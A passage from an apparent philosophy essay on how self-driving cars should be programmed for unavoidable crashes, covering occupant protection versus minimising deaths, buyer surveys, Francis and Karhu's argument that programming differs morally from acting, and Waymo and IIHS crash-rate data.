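Millar himself would let the passenger decide. In The Conversation, he argues that the tunnel case has no single right answer and that the passenger faces something like an end-of-life decision. Doctors let cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and he thinks designers should likewise respect a passenger's wishes.

But a patient who refuses chemotherapy decides only about her own life, while the passenger would also decide about the child's. Another commenter on the Oxford post offered a closer analogy, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them choose who gets it.

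Consent is a better argument for selling minimising cars than for selling cars that protect their occupants. If a buyer knows that her car may sacrifice her and chooses it anyway, the company does not betray her when the car swerves in version A. Her consent does not cover her children, or a friend who accepts a lift. Nor can a buyer's choice justify a car that protects its occupants at the expense of pedestrians, because the pedestrians never agreed to that setting.

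Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that selfish settings use other people merely as means. He can presume that a delivery driver consents to bringing him a pizza, but not to being run over to stop Bracanović's car from hitting a truck. The example is convincing because the driver's body stops the car. In the tunnel case, the passenger would be just as safe if the child were not there. The child can therefore complain that the car kills her without her consent, but not that it uses her merely as a means.

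Bracanović makes the same objection to compulsory minimising, under which the state would sacrifice passengers without asking them. He proposes giving cars no rule for choosing between lives. But in version A, a car that just braked in its lane would spare the occupant and kill the five, as would a car programmed to protect its occupant.

### The Mercedes statement

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, seemed to say that the company would build cars that put their occupants first. He told Car and Driver at the Paris motor show that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car". carsales' *Save the driver, says Benz* reported that the company had settled the question "unequivocally".

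Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes, soon denied this in a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. It said that Car and Driver had misquoted von Hugo. It also said that neither programmers nor machines may weigh the value of human lives, that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law would not permit such a decision. Car and Driver had not heard of any error when Jalopnik asked. Whatever von Hugo said, the episode is poor evidence that Mercedes ever programmed a car to put its occupants first. Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress* (2021) describes a different standard, which measures automated systems against the reactions of "model drivers".

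Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, quotes von Hugo as saying that it is better to save the people you know you can save, because if you sacrifice the car, the people you initially saved might still die in the chaos of the crash.

This is an argument about probabilities, which the minimising rule already takes into account. In version A, staying on course causes five deaths. Swerving causes one, plus five times the chance that each pedestrian dies anyway, so staying on course would be better only if that chance were above 80%. But von Hugo has a point about the tunnel, where hitting the child causes one death and swerving causes one plus the chance that the child dies too. If there is any such chance, the minimising rule itself favours the passenger.

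The Prindle Institute objected that Mercedes would let rich people buy safety by putting everyone else at greater risk. Rich people can already buy safer cars, but an airbag protects its owner without making pedestrians less safe. In version A, the occupant-protective rule saves the buyer by letting her car kill other people. A Jalopnik writer thought the announcement sounded "almost monstrous", partly because most Mercedes owners are rich. He added that announcing the opposite would have driven buyers away.

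### What people would buy

The best-known evidence about those buyers is more than ten years old. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Science published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys from June to November 2015. They paid American residents 25 cents each to take part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

| Study | Participants | Subject | Result |
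|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger for ten pedestrians | 76% thought it the more moral choice |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing one passenger for 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car to ride in with a relative | Median likelihood 19 out of 100 if it minimised deaths, 50 if it protected passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Sharing out 100 points among kinds of car | A car that would kill its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a purchase |
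| 5 | 376 | Enforcing such sacrifices by law | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | Median likelihood 21 with the law, 59 without |

Most participants thought cars that minimise deaths were morally better and were happy for other people to have them, but preferred a different kind for themselves. The researchers call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to benefit from other people's sacrifices without risking their own life. Participants disliked the obvious remedy, a law requiring everyone's car to minimise deaths.

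In the second study, only 23% of participants thought that the car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian, so a designer cannot assume that nobody would object to swerving in the tunnel case. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

These were opinions about products that almost nobody could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap might not persist. Feess and Muehlheusser (2024) still describe the same conflict in *Autonomous Vehicles*, concluding from recent studies that most people want cars to minimise harm but are more willing to use one that puts their own safety first. A representative survey in Germany by Krügel and a colleague was more encouraging. It presented traffic situations in which the car's position on the road determined how much risk each person faced, but no one was certain to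 die. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. People may therefore accept a car that gives a cyclist more room at slight risk to themselves, even if they would reject one that would kill them to save strangers.

### A prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people who insist on choosing their own settings make themselves less safe. Suppose you will be in one crash like version A, with an equal chance of being any of the six people. Your chance of dying depends on how you set your own car and on how everyone else sets theirs:

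| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1 in 6 | 6 in 6 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 5 in 6 |

Your own setting matters only if you are the occupant. Whatever the others choose, a car that protects you lowers your chance of dying by one in six. The same is true for each of them, so everyone chooses protection, and everyone's chance of dying is five in six. If everyone had chosen to minimise deaths, it would have been one in six. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. As Bracanović explains the argument, even people who start with an unselfish setting will eventually notice that others are taking advantage of them, and switch.

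Gogoll and Müller's own example is less extreme. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their paper, Pan (2022) describes three people in two cars, with each person equally likely to be in either. If the cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If they protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, since the car whose occupants survive is as likely to be carrying one person as two. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single setting through an industry standard that binds manufacturers. They sum up the setting as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

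This is a serious challenge to any defence of the occupant-protective rule that appeals to self-interest. A person with a prerogative may give it up, and here she would have a selfish reason to do so, provided that everyone else did the same. But the calculation, like the ex ante argument for swerving, relies on her being equally likely to be any of the people involved. Suppose instead that she travels everywhere by car and would be the occupant in 70% of the crashes of this kind that might involve her. Her chance of dying in such a crash would be 70% if every car minimised deaths and 30% if every car protected its occupants. With five pedestrians to each occupant, most people would gain if every car had to minimise deaths, but the heaviest car users might not, and they would need a moral reason to accept the requirement.

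Bracanović worries instead that requiring cars to minimise deaths could have side effects like those of the survival lottery, a scheme that Harris described in 1975. In the lottery, a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them so that their organs can save two or more others. The scheme might save lives overall, yet many utilitarians would reject it because of the terror it would cause. Passengers' fear of minimising cars would matter even to someone who cared only about the death toll, because frightened people might go on driving themselves.

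### Saving more lives by protecting buyers

Bonnefon and colleagues recognised that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might delay the switch to self-driving cars for so long that more people died from the delay than the law saved. Suppose that human driving causes 100 deaths a year, that a fleet made up only of cars that minimise deaths would cause 20, and that a fleet made up only of cars that protect their occupants would cause 21. These figures are invented, as are the adoption rates below. Suppose also that each kind of driving causes deaths in proportion to its share of all driving.

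| | Share of driving | Deaths caused by self-driving cars | Deaths caused by human drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising cars | 50% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Occupant-protective cars | 80% | 16.8 | 20 | 36.8 |

The occupant-protective cars save 23.2 more lives a year than the minimising cars, although each one is slightly more dangerous. Switching all driving to them would save 79 lives. Minimising cars save 40 lives at 50% adoption, so occupant-protective cars save more than that once they account for more than about 51% (40/79) of driving.

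The result would hold even if the occupant-protective fleet were considerably less safe than the minimising fleet, because most of the benefit comes from replacing human drivers. At 80% adoption, the occupant-protective cars would still lead to fewer deaths overall unless a full fleet of them caused more than 50 deaths a year, two and a half times as many as the minimising fleet.

This calculation counts every death equally, and the best policy is the one that leads to the fewest. Defenders of the minimising rule apply the same standard to a single crash. Someone who accepts that standard can't dismiss the occupant-protective rule just because it would kill five people in version A. She also has to count the people who die because others refused to buy the car that would have saved those five. The monster charge would also be weak against a designer who chose the occupant-protective rule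 in order to save lives.

The same reasoning makes her support for the rule conditional. If buyers stopped caring how their cars behaved in rare crashes, adoption would be the same under either rule, and the minimising cars would save more lives. The same would happen if the government banned human driving. *Why Self-Driving Cars Must NOT Be Programmed to Kill* mentions that possibility, along with heavy taxes on manual cars. With a ban, full adoption would leave 20 deaths if cars minimised deaths and 21 if they protected their occupants.

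The case for protecting occupants also doesn't imply that they should have absolute priority. Feess and Muehlheusser use game theory to ask how much protection a regulator should allow, given that buyers want more of it than would minimise harm in a crash. They conclude that the regulator has to set the level rather high to get enough of the cars onto the road. As the cars become safer relative to human drivers, the best level may go up or down. It might rise because each additional user then prevents more deaths, or fall because people then have a better reason to switch without extra protection. Another benefit they find is that pedestrians and cyclists take more care when cars protect their drivers more. An earlier version of the paper, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), presents the regulator's choice as a conflict between minimising harm once a crash is unavoidable (ex post efficiency) and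 getting people to adopt the safer technology in the first place (ex ante efficiency).

Buyers cannot defend themselves with the adoption argument as easily as regulators can. In 1992 the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument may be good advice for the parents, but the kidnapper can hardly use it to justify himself, because he is the one refusing to return the child without payment. A regulator who allows occupant-protective cars can tell pedestrians that fewer of them will die than if people went on driving themselves, if the figures support this. A buyer who says the same is in a position more like the kidnapper's, because he has to admit that pedestrians would be safer still if he were willing to buy a car that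 did not put its occupants first.

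## Whether programming a machine is morally like acting oneself

Kauppinen worked out how to program Sherry's car by asking what a third party with a remote control ought to do with it. This assumes that the same moral rules apply to making a car do something now and to programming it to do the same thing later. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) call this assumption the Reduction to Acts Thesis and argue that it is false.

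According to the thesis, it is permissible to program a machine to act in a certain way in a situation if and only if an impartial human may act that way in the same situation. Francis and Karhu treat two situations as the same when the options have the same morally relevant effects, so it makes no difference whether a person or a computer turns the wheel. Because the human must be impartial, the test is what somebody with nothing at stake may do, even though a driver in version A may have a prerogative to save herself.

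People on both sides assume, usually without saying so, that programming a machine is morally like acting oneself. Those who think the car must swerve often start from Foot's tram driver, who must steer towards the one man. Lawlor started from a surgeon who may not operate and concluded that a car may not mount the pavement. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, think minimising harm is not enough, but they base their additional constraints on what Foot and Thomson wrote about people choosing on the spot. If the assumption is false, Foot could be right about the tram driver, or Lawlor about the surgeon, without settling what a designer may do.

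### Giving a machine a disposition

The simplest argument for the thesis is that we should program machines to do what they ought to do, which is whatever a human ought to do in their place. Francis and Karhu reply that the machines we can build today have no duties. As Thomson pointed out in 2008, a toaster ought, in one sense, to toast bread, because one that doesn't is defective. But in that sense a robotic weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised soldier orders it to, even at an innocent civilian, and a human operator plainly ought not to make it fire at one.

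A programmer also does something different from a driver. If she programs a car to brake hard whenever it is about to hit a pedestrian, she gives it a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way. This is different from making it brake, because the car may face that situation several times or never. Francis and Karhu think the morality of programming is much closer to the morality of acquiring dispositions than to that of acting.

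Programming a machine to do something can differ morally from doing it oneself when other people know how the machine will respond. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. It announces that the robots will respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which will kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If this deters every kidnapper, nobody dies, so installing the program may well be permissible. But if somebody took a hostage anyway, it would be wrong for a human operator to order the same attack.

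Crisp's suggestion that cars might keep going to deter people from stepping into the road works in the same way. Conversely, Francis and Karhu think it can be wrong to program a machine to do something a person is permitted to do. Lin's motorcyclists could be an example, since it might be reasonable for a single driver to aim for the rider with the helmet, but not for a fleet of cars to follow that rule when riders know about it.

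Francis and Karhu consider replacing the thesis with one about dispositions. Under this alternative, it is permissible to program a machine to act a certain way if and only if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations may acquire a disposition to act that way. They are undecided about it. One reason for doubt is that a disposition to act immorally may be bad for the person who has it, even if she never acts on it, and nothing similar seems true of a machine.

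That difference also weakens the monster charge. A police officer who trained herself to kill hostages without hesitating would become a frightening person. The programmer of the robots need not change, and she may write the program because she cares about people who might become hostages. We therefore cannot infer her character from what her machines would do.

### Rare crashes

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves challenged the link between acting and programming in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017). According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains their chapter, their main claim is that an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents. A thing without duties, such as a boulder rolling down a hill, cannot violate a constraint, so we can only hope that it hits as few people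 as possible. But Talbot and his colleagues did not infer that people may build consequentialist robots, because the builders are moral agents and constraints still apply to them.

They also argued that constraints may have less force when the harm is very unlikely. Suppose it is wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches. It might still be permissible to expose someone to a 0.01% risk of death for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. This could be true if, as the probabilities fall, the reason against harming weakens more than proportionally while the reason to provide a benefit weakens only in proportion. A programmer could then permissibly ignore constraints in situations that her car will almost certainly never encounter.

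Francis and Karhu find it surprising that probability should affect reasons against harming so differently from reasons to benefit. They note that Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach's decision theory for people who think no number of headaches can outweigh a death does not allow this difference.

Their other objection is that carmakers program many cars at once. If a company sells 100,000 cars, and each has a 0.01% chance of getting into the situation, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045%. The company should expect about ten such crashes, so it cannot excuse its rule by saying that the rule will probably never kill anyone.

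A defender of Talbot and his colleagues could answer that the risk to each person is still small. If ten bystanders die out of ten million people equally at risk, each person's risk is one in a million. The risk therefore looks negligible if one considers each potential victim, but not if one considers the company, which is almost certain to kill somebody. Francis and Karhu's own argument is about the risk to each person and does not require that risk to be small.

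### The medical robot

Three unconscious patients, Ali (blood type A), Bianca (B) and Annabelle (AB), have the same rare disease and are connected to a medical robot. The disease will soon develop into an A, B or AB stage, each equally likely, and the stage will be the same in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, saving the two who would have died and killing the one who would have lived. The robot can give the drug to all three patients or to none.

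| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

In Case One, a human directs the robot after learning which stage the disease has reached. If the disease is at the A stage, giving the drug means knowingly killing Ali, who would otherwise be fine, to save the other two. Francis and Karhu expect most people to balk at this, including many who would turn the trolley. The case resembles Foot's example of the lethal gas.

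In Case Two, the disease has reached one of the stages, but the human does not know which and must decide immediately. For each patient, two of the three possible stages are fatal without the drug and only one is fatal with it. The drug cuts everyone's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible.

In Case Three, the disease has not yet developed, and a programmer must decide now, irreversibly, whether the robot will give the drug when it does. By then the robot will have data showing the stage, and so which patient the drug will kill. The programmer doesn't know this when she decides, so for her, as in Case Two, the program cuts each patient's risk from 2/3 to 1/3. If she may install the program, she may program the robot to do what a human would be wrong to do in Case One, and the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

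Francis and Karhu use an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare to defend giving the drug as permissible even in Case Two, where it is certain to kill one patient. Case Four is the same as Case Two except that there are three drugs, each of which affects only one patient. Giving Ali his drug lowers his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and makes no difference to anybody else. If it kills him, the operator will have killed him rather than let him die, but that seems too small a consideration to justify leaving him in much greater danger. Likewise, a surgeon may perform an operation that has a 1/3 chance of killing an unconscious patient if his cancer would otherwise have a 2/3 chance of killing him.

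The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle, whatever the operator has already given the others. So the operator may give all three drugs, which has exactly the same effects as giving the single drug in Case Two. Hare (2016) concludes more generally in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that when an act has the best expected outcome for each person, one should do it, even if a theory based on constraints forbids it.

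### Knowing that someone will die

One objection appeals to what the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve call the Principle of Full Information: if you know that you would rightly prefer one option to another whatever the facts turned out to be, you should prefer it now. In Case Two, the operator knows that she would refuse to give the drug if she learned the stage of the disease, whether it was A, B or AB. So she should refuse without knowing the stage, and so should the programmer in Case Three.

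Francis and Karhu reply that common sense already conflicts with this principle. Many people think we ought to prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. But delivering aspirin puts more lorries on the road, and the extra traffic is bound to kill a few people. If we knew who would die, we would presumably stop the deliveries. The principle implies that we should stop them now, and hardly anyone believes that. The principle also doesn't apply to each separate drug in Case Four, because Ali's drug would save him at two stages and kill him at the third.

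This reply shows that something must be given up, but a utilitarian would keep the principle. She would give the drug in all four cases, including Case One, so she does not need to distinguish programming from acting. The medical robot example is mainly useful to people who believe in constraints, because it gives them a way to accept a machine that sometimes kills one person to save more while still insisting that a human may not.

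In 2015 Johann Frick tried to rule out that approach with what he calls the Decomposition Test. It applies to any procedure with several stages, each carried out by a person or by a substitute for one, such as a programmed machine. Frick thinks adopting such a procedure is permissible only if what happens at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. In Case Three, the robot gives the drug when it is already clear that Ali, say, will die. Nobody can justify that to Ali then, so the program fails the test.

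Frick supports the test with an example about a hundred children with paraplegia. A doctor could start an automatic process that picks ten of them by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Even if a 90% chance of a cure is worth a 10% risk of death to each child, starting the process seems wrong. Yet Frick would allow the doctor to give every child a pill with the same risk and the same chance of a cure. He thinks the difference is that the process kills ten children after it has picked them out.

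Francis and Karhu object that a machine's behaviour cannot be justified or unjustified. We can ask only whether somebody was right to program the machine and to start it. They also change Frick's example so that the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random, and researchers then use the bodies to find the cure. None of the children objected to this use of their bodies. This procedure passes Frick's test, because nobody kills a child who has already lost the lottery, but it seems just as wrong as the first one. The likelier explanation for why both are wrong is that they involve killing children in order to use their bodies.

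That is a good reply to the example, but the test might still be correct for another reason. If the test is correct, it counts against programming the swerve in version B. Nobody can predict how the pill will affect any particular child, whereas a car that follows the minimising rule detects the bystander on the pavement with its sensors and then steers into her.

Francis and Karhu also face a problem about changing one's mind. Suppose the robot has an off switch, the disease has reached the A stage, and the robot is about to give Ali the drug that will kill him. If it would be wrong for a person to give him the drug, it seems right to press the switch. So Francis and Karhu appear to recommend installing a program and then stopping it from doing what it was installed to do, which is irrational.

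The first of their two answers is to limit their claim to cases in which nobody can interfere later. There is no point in installing a program that we know we would stop.

The second is that a fair procedure can change what we may do afterwards. Suppose we can give ten people 10 units of a resource each, or give eight of them 12 units each and the other two only 5 each. If we choose the two losers by lottery, each person's expected share is 10.6 units, so everyone has reason to prefer the lottery. After the draw, we could still divide everything equally, and the two losers would be glad if we did. But it seems that, having held the lottery, we should stick to the result. Similarly, if we programmed a machine on terms that were good for everyone, it may be permissible not to interfere.

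Cars largely avoid this problem. Nobody can intervene in the half second between the car detecting the bystander and swerving. The company can change the rule between crashes, but then it again does not know who the next victims will be, so its reasons for installing the rule are still reasons to keep it.

### Who is likely to be on the pavement

Suppose six people know that a crash like version B is coming, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. As in version A, each person's risk of death is 5/6 if the car stays on course and 1/6 if it swerves. The programmer is in the same situation as in Case Three. All six have reason to want the swerve, although the car will kill one of them, who will have been safe until then.

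Hare's argument has a counterpart here too. Imagine six streets with one person in each. Five of the people are in the road and one is on the pavement, but you don't know who is where. A car that cannot stop is coming down each street, and you can make it either stay on course or swerve onto the pavement. Ann is one of the six. Swerving in her street cuts her risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6 and affects nobody else, so you should surely do it. If you do the same in every street, five people live and one dies, as in version B.

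A critic could say that the person who dies in the six streets dies because of an attempt to save her, whereas the bystander in version B dies because of an attempt to save others. But if all six share the risk equally, the programmer can truthfully tell each of them that she chose the rule for that person's sake too.

She cannot say this if the risks are too unequal, as they were for the heaviest car users in version A. A waiter who serves customers on the pavement all day may rarely cross a road. If he is involved in such a crash, there may be a 90% chance that he is the one on the pavement. His risk of death is then 10% if the car stays on course and 90% if it swerves. Swerving raises the risk for anyone who is more than 50% likely to be the bystander and lowers it for anyone less likely than that. The argument therefore doesn't require equal risks, but it fails for the waiter and for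 people who sell newspapers or sleep on the pavement. The programmer knows that there are such people, even though she doesn't know their names.

If she programs the swerve anyway, she worsens the waiter's prospects to improve other people's. That is much closer to a driver steering into someone to save five, and the medical robot case gives her no reason to think she may do it.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises the further difficulty that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her. Suppose Ann will be the bystander in the next crash. Her risk from the swerve is 1/6 under the description "Ann", but 100% under the description "the person who will be on the pavement", and under that second description staying on course would have been better for her. Both descriptions pick out the same woman, so "better for everyone" has no definite meaning until we say which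 descriptions count. A defender can answer that names are the natural choice, since people know their own names and don't know where they will be standing. But the waiter also knows his job, so somebody still has to decide how much of what people know about themselves to include.

### The survival lottery and the ambulance

When Gogoll and Müller argued for compulsory minimising, they relied on the idea that nobody has grounds for complaint if everyone shares the risks equally. Hübner and White answer them with Harris's survival lottery.

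Suppose that in a country of ten million people, 1,000 die each year because they need an organ, and that one healthy person's organs can save five of them. With the lottery, doctors would kill 200 healthy people a year and nobody would die for lack of an organ. If everyone is equally likely to fall ill, each person's yearly risk would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. That is the same fivefold reduction as in version B, yet most people find the lottery appalling.

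There is a mathematical reason why the argument does not distinguish between the two. Hübner and White compare it with a model by the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined a person choosing between societies with an equal chance of occupying each of *N* positions in them. Her expected welfare is the average across those positions, so if she is self-interested, she will choose the society with the highest average. If deaths are what matter, her chance of dying is the number of deaths divided by *N*, so the rule with the fewest deaths is always best for her. Equal risk therefore supports anything that reduces the number of deaths, however it does so. Hübner and White add that Harsanyi was distributing resources, whereas Gogoll and Müller are distributing deaths and injuries.

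People who believe in constraints could accept the ex ante argument for version B and still reject the lottery, because the lottery uses its victims, as Thomson's surgeon does, and the swerve does not. Francis and Karhu explained Frick's example in a similar way. But in another case, nobody uses the victim.

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) describe a variation on Kamm's imagined ambulance. A community is thinking of buying an ambulance with an onboard computer and special brakes that make it impossible to stop when it is hurrying to hospital and can save more patients only by running someone over. Everyone in the community is equally likely to need the ambulance and to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen nevertheless think that the community may not run such a service, for the same reason that a person may not drive over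 somebody to reach five others in danger of drowning.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the community's motives make no difference to whether buying the ambulance seems wrong. It still seems wrong to them even if the community isn't trying to get around a rule that would bind a human driver. The community might want this model because it usually gets patients to hospital more efficiently, or the law might require every vehicle to drive itself, so that nobody would think of the computer as standing in for a person.

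The ambulance is a stronger counterexample than the survival lottery, but like Woollard's hospital car, it differs from version B because it harms nobody if it stops, whereas the car in version B runs over five people if it stays on course. Somebody who thinks killing is worse than letting die has a reason to stop the ambulance that does not apply to the car, so she can condemn the special brakes and still think the car may swerve.

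If we conclude from the ambulance case that good prospects for everyone never justify causing a death, we also lose a natural defence of allowing ordinary driving. The defence is that although driving will kill innocent people who would otherwise have been safe, nearly everybody is better off with roads and vehicles than without them. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a similar defence of driving to the supermarket, which may eventually lead to deaths that nobody can foresee, and they use the ambulance case to reject it. They present this as a serious problem for people who believe in constraints, because they argue in the rest of their paper that without such a defence these people would have to do as little as possible.

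Francis and Karhu take no position on how much the ex ante argument justifies. They claim only that an act gains some justification from being in everyone's interest beforehand. In version B, as long as nobody is in the waiter's position, that would give the programmer a reason for the swerve that a driver does not have. That reason may not be strong enough to outweigh the bystander's claim.

### An algorithm as a policy

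Jaques has a different objection to inferring how cars should act from how drivers should act. She writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". In the Moral Machine experiment, people judged what one car should do on one occasion, and their answers were meant to inform a rule for every car. But an answer that is acceptable once may be terrible as a rule. She thinks we should instead ask what kind of world the rule would create, and who would gain and lose in it.

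One of her examples is a rule, perhaps tempting in a single crash, that cars should hit an elderly person to spare a baby in a pushchair. She asks us to picture a supermarket car park where cars follow this rule. Children dart about, knowing that the cars will avoid them, and the cars veer around them and almost certainly run over old people. Old people would lose access to public space, although they have as much right to go shopping as anyone else.

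Her picture is exaggerated, because a car moving slowly through a car park can nearly always stop before hitting anybody. But her objection doesn't depend on the number of deaths. Even if the rule killed only one old person a year, it would put the burden on the same group every time, and its members could do nothing to escape it. The ex ante argument fails here too, since an 80-year-old has no chance of being the baby.

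The minimising rule does not depend on anyone's age, and someone who is alone on the pavement today may be one of five people in the road tomorrow. So Jaques's example does not defeat it in the way that it defeats a rule based on age, wealth or fitness. But the rule may still put more risk on some people than on others. A person who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than a parent with three children. If old people are more often out alone, they would bear more of the risk. We would need traffic data to know how much more, and it might be very little.

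Lin's motorcyclists are a clearer problem. A University of Colorado teaching handout says that steering into the rider with the helmet seems like "punishing" that rider for being more responsible. The minimising rule creates the kind of pattern that worries Jaques here, even though it counts only expected deaths.

She also discusses the swerve in version B, or something close to it. She argues that if cars always avoided people in the street by driving onto the pavement, it would make sense for everybody to walk in the street, because the pavement would be too dangerous. But the minimising rule sends a car onto the pavement only when it cannot stop and there are fewer people there. Someone who walks in the road is exposed to every car that cannot stop, including those with no better option than to hit her. The pavement would become slightly more dangerous than it is now but would probably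 still be much safer than the road.

Jaques also thinks it would be wrong to spare only pedestrians who are obeying the rules, since that would amount to the death penalty for jaywalking. She would rather change the street, with guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines, so that fewer cars are unable to stop. For the crashes that remain, she suggests that a partly random rule might be fairest. In version B, giving each side an even chance would lead to as many deaths as Taurek's coin toss.

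A defender of the minimising rule can accept much of this, since she also counts the deaths that a rule causes by changing how people behave. She disagrees with Jaques only where a policy saves the most lives overall but puts the risk on one group. Jaques would regard the unequal risk as a serious objection to the policy, while someone who counts only deaths would see no objection.

### Being allowed to and having to

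Francis and Karhu's thesis and their conclusion about Case Three are both about what it is permissible to program. If that conclusion also applies to version B, a designer is permitted to program the swerve, even if a driver is not permitted to swerve. This permission alone does not oblige the designer to program it.

Case Four comes closer to establishing a duty. If the operator refused to give Ali his drug, Ali could complain that she had left him with twice the risk of death for no benefit to anyone. But the operator is treating Ali, and a doctor usually has to do what is best for each patient. A carmaker has no such relationship with the people on the street. It must not endanger them carelessly, but we cannot assume that it must also choose the rule that gives each of them the best chance, because that is what the argument for a duty to minimise was supposed to show.

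Kacper Kowalczyk states a stronger principle that would establish that duty: one should not choose an option if another available option has a better prospect for everyone affected. When all six people in version B share the risk equally, staying on course gives each of them a worse prospect, so a designer who accepts this principle has to program the swerve. But she would also have to support the survival lottery and the ambulance with special brakes whenever the risks were equal. Anyone who rejects those schemes has to restrict the principle, and it is hard to find a restriction that excludes the ambulance but still requires the swerve. The car harms someone either way, which may show that swerving is permissible, but Kamm's doubts about the tram driver suggest that this is not enough to show that swerving is required.

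The principle also applies only if the option is worse for everyone. The waiter is better off if the car stays on course, so even one person like him is enough to keep the principle from applying to version B. A company that sells cars nationwide can be sure there are many such people. It could still argue that their losses are smaller than everyone else's gains, but that means adding up gains and losses across different people, which the appeal to everyone's interests was meant to make unnecessary.

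## What today's machines can do, and which duty that supports

The duty to minimise applies only to machines that can reliably tell which of their options would kill fewer people. The good safety record of self-driving cars does not show that they can. They may crash less often than human drivers simply because they don't speed and can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. To minimise deaths when a crash is unavoidable, a car must predict who would die if it braked and who would die if it swerved. Even a taxi driver who has gone forty years without an accident may be very bad at this. The safety record therefore supports the duty to deploy, but a defender of the duty to minimise needs evidence that the cars can make such predictions.

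### How often driverless cars crash

Most of the evidence is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because its competitors publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It estimates that number from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for those crashes to account for this.

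| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

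Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small could be low by luck, but its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

The newest peer-reviewed study, by researchers at Waymo, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, it found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The cars did not have a significantly higher rate of any of the eleven crash types studied.

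The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city, which ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are not strictly comparable, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and studied an earlier period, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the company's figures alone.

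### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo concedes that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. American drivers have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.4 in 271 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none about 14% of the time. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, estimates that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles, according to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026).

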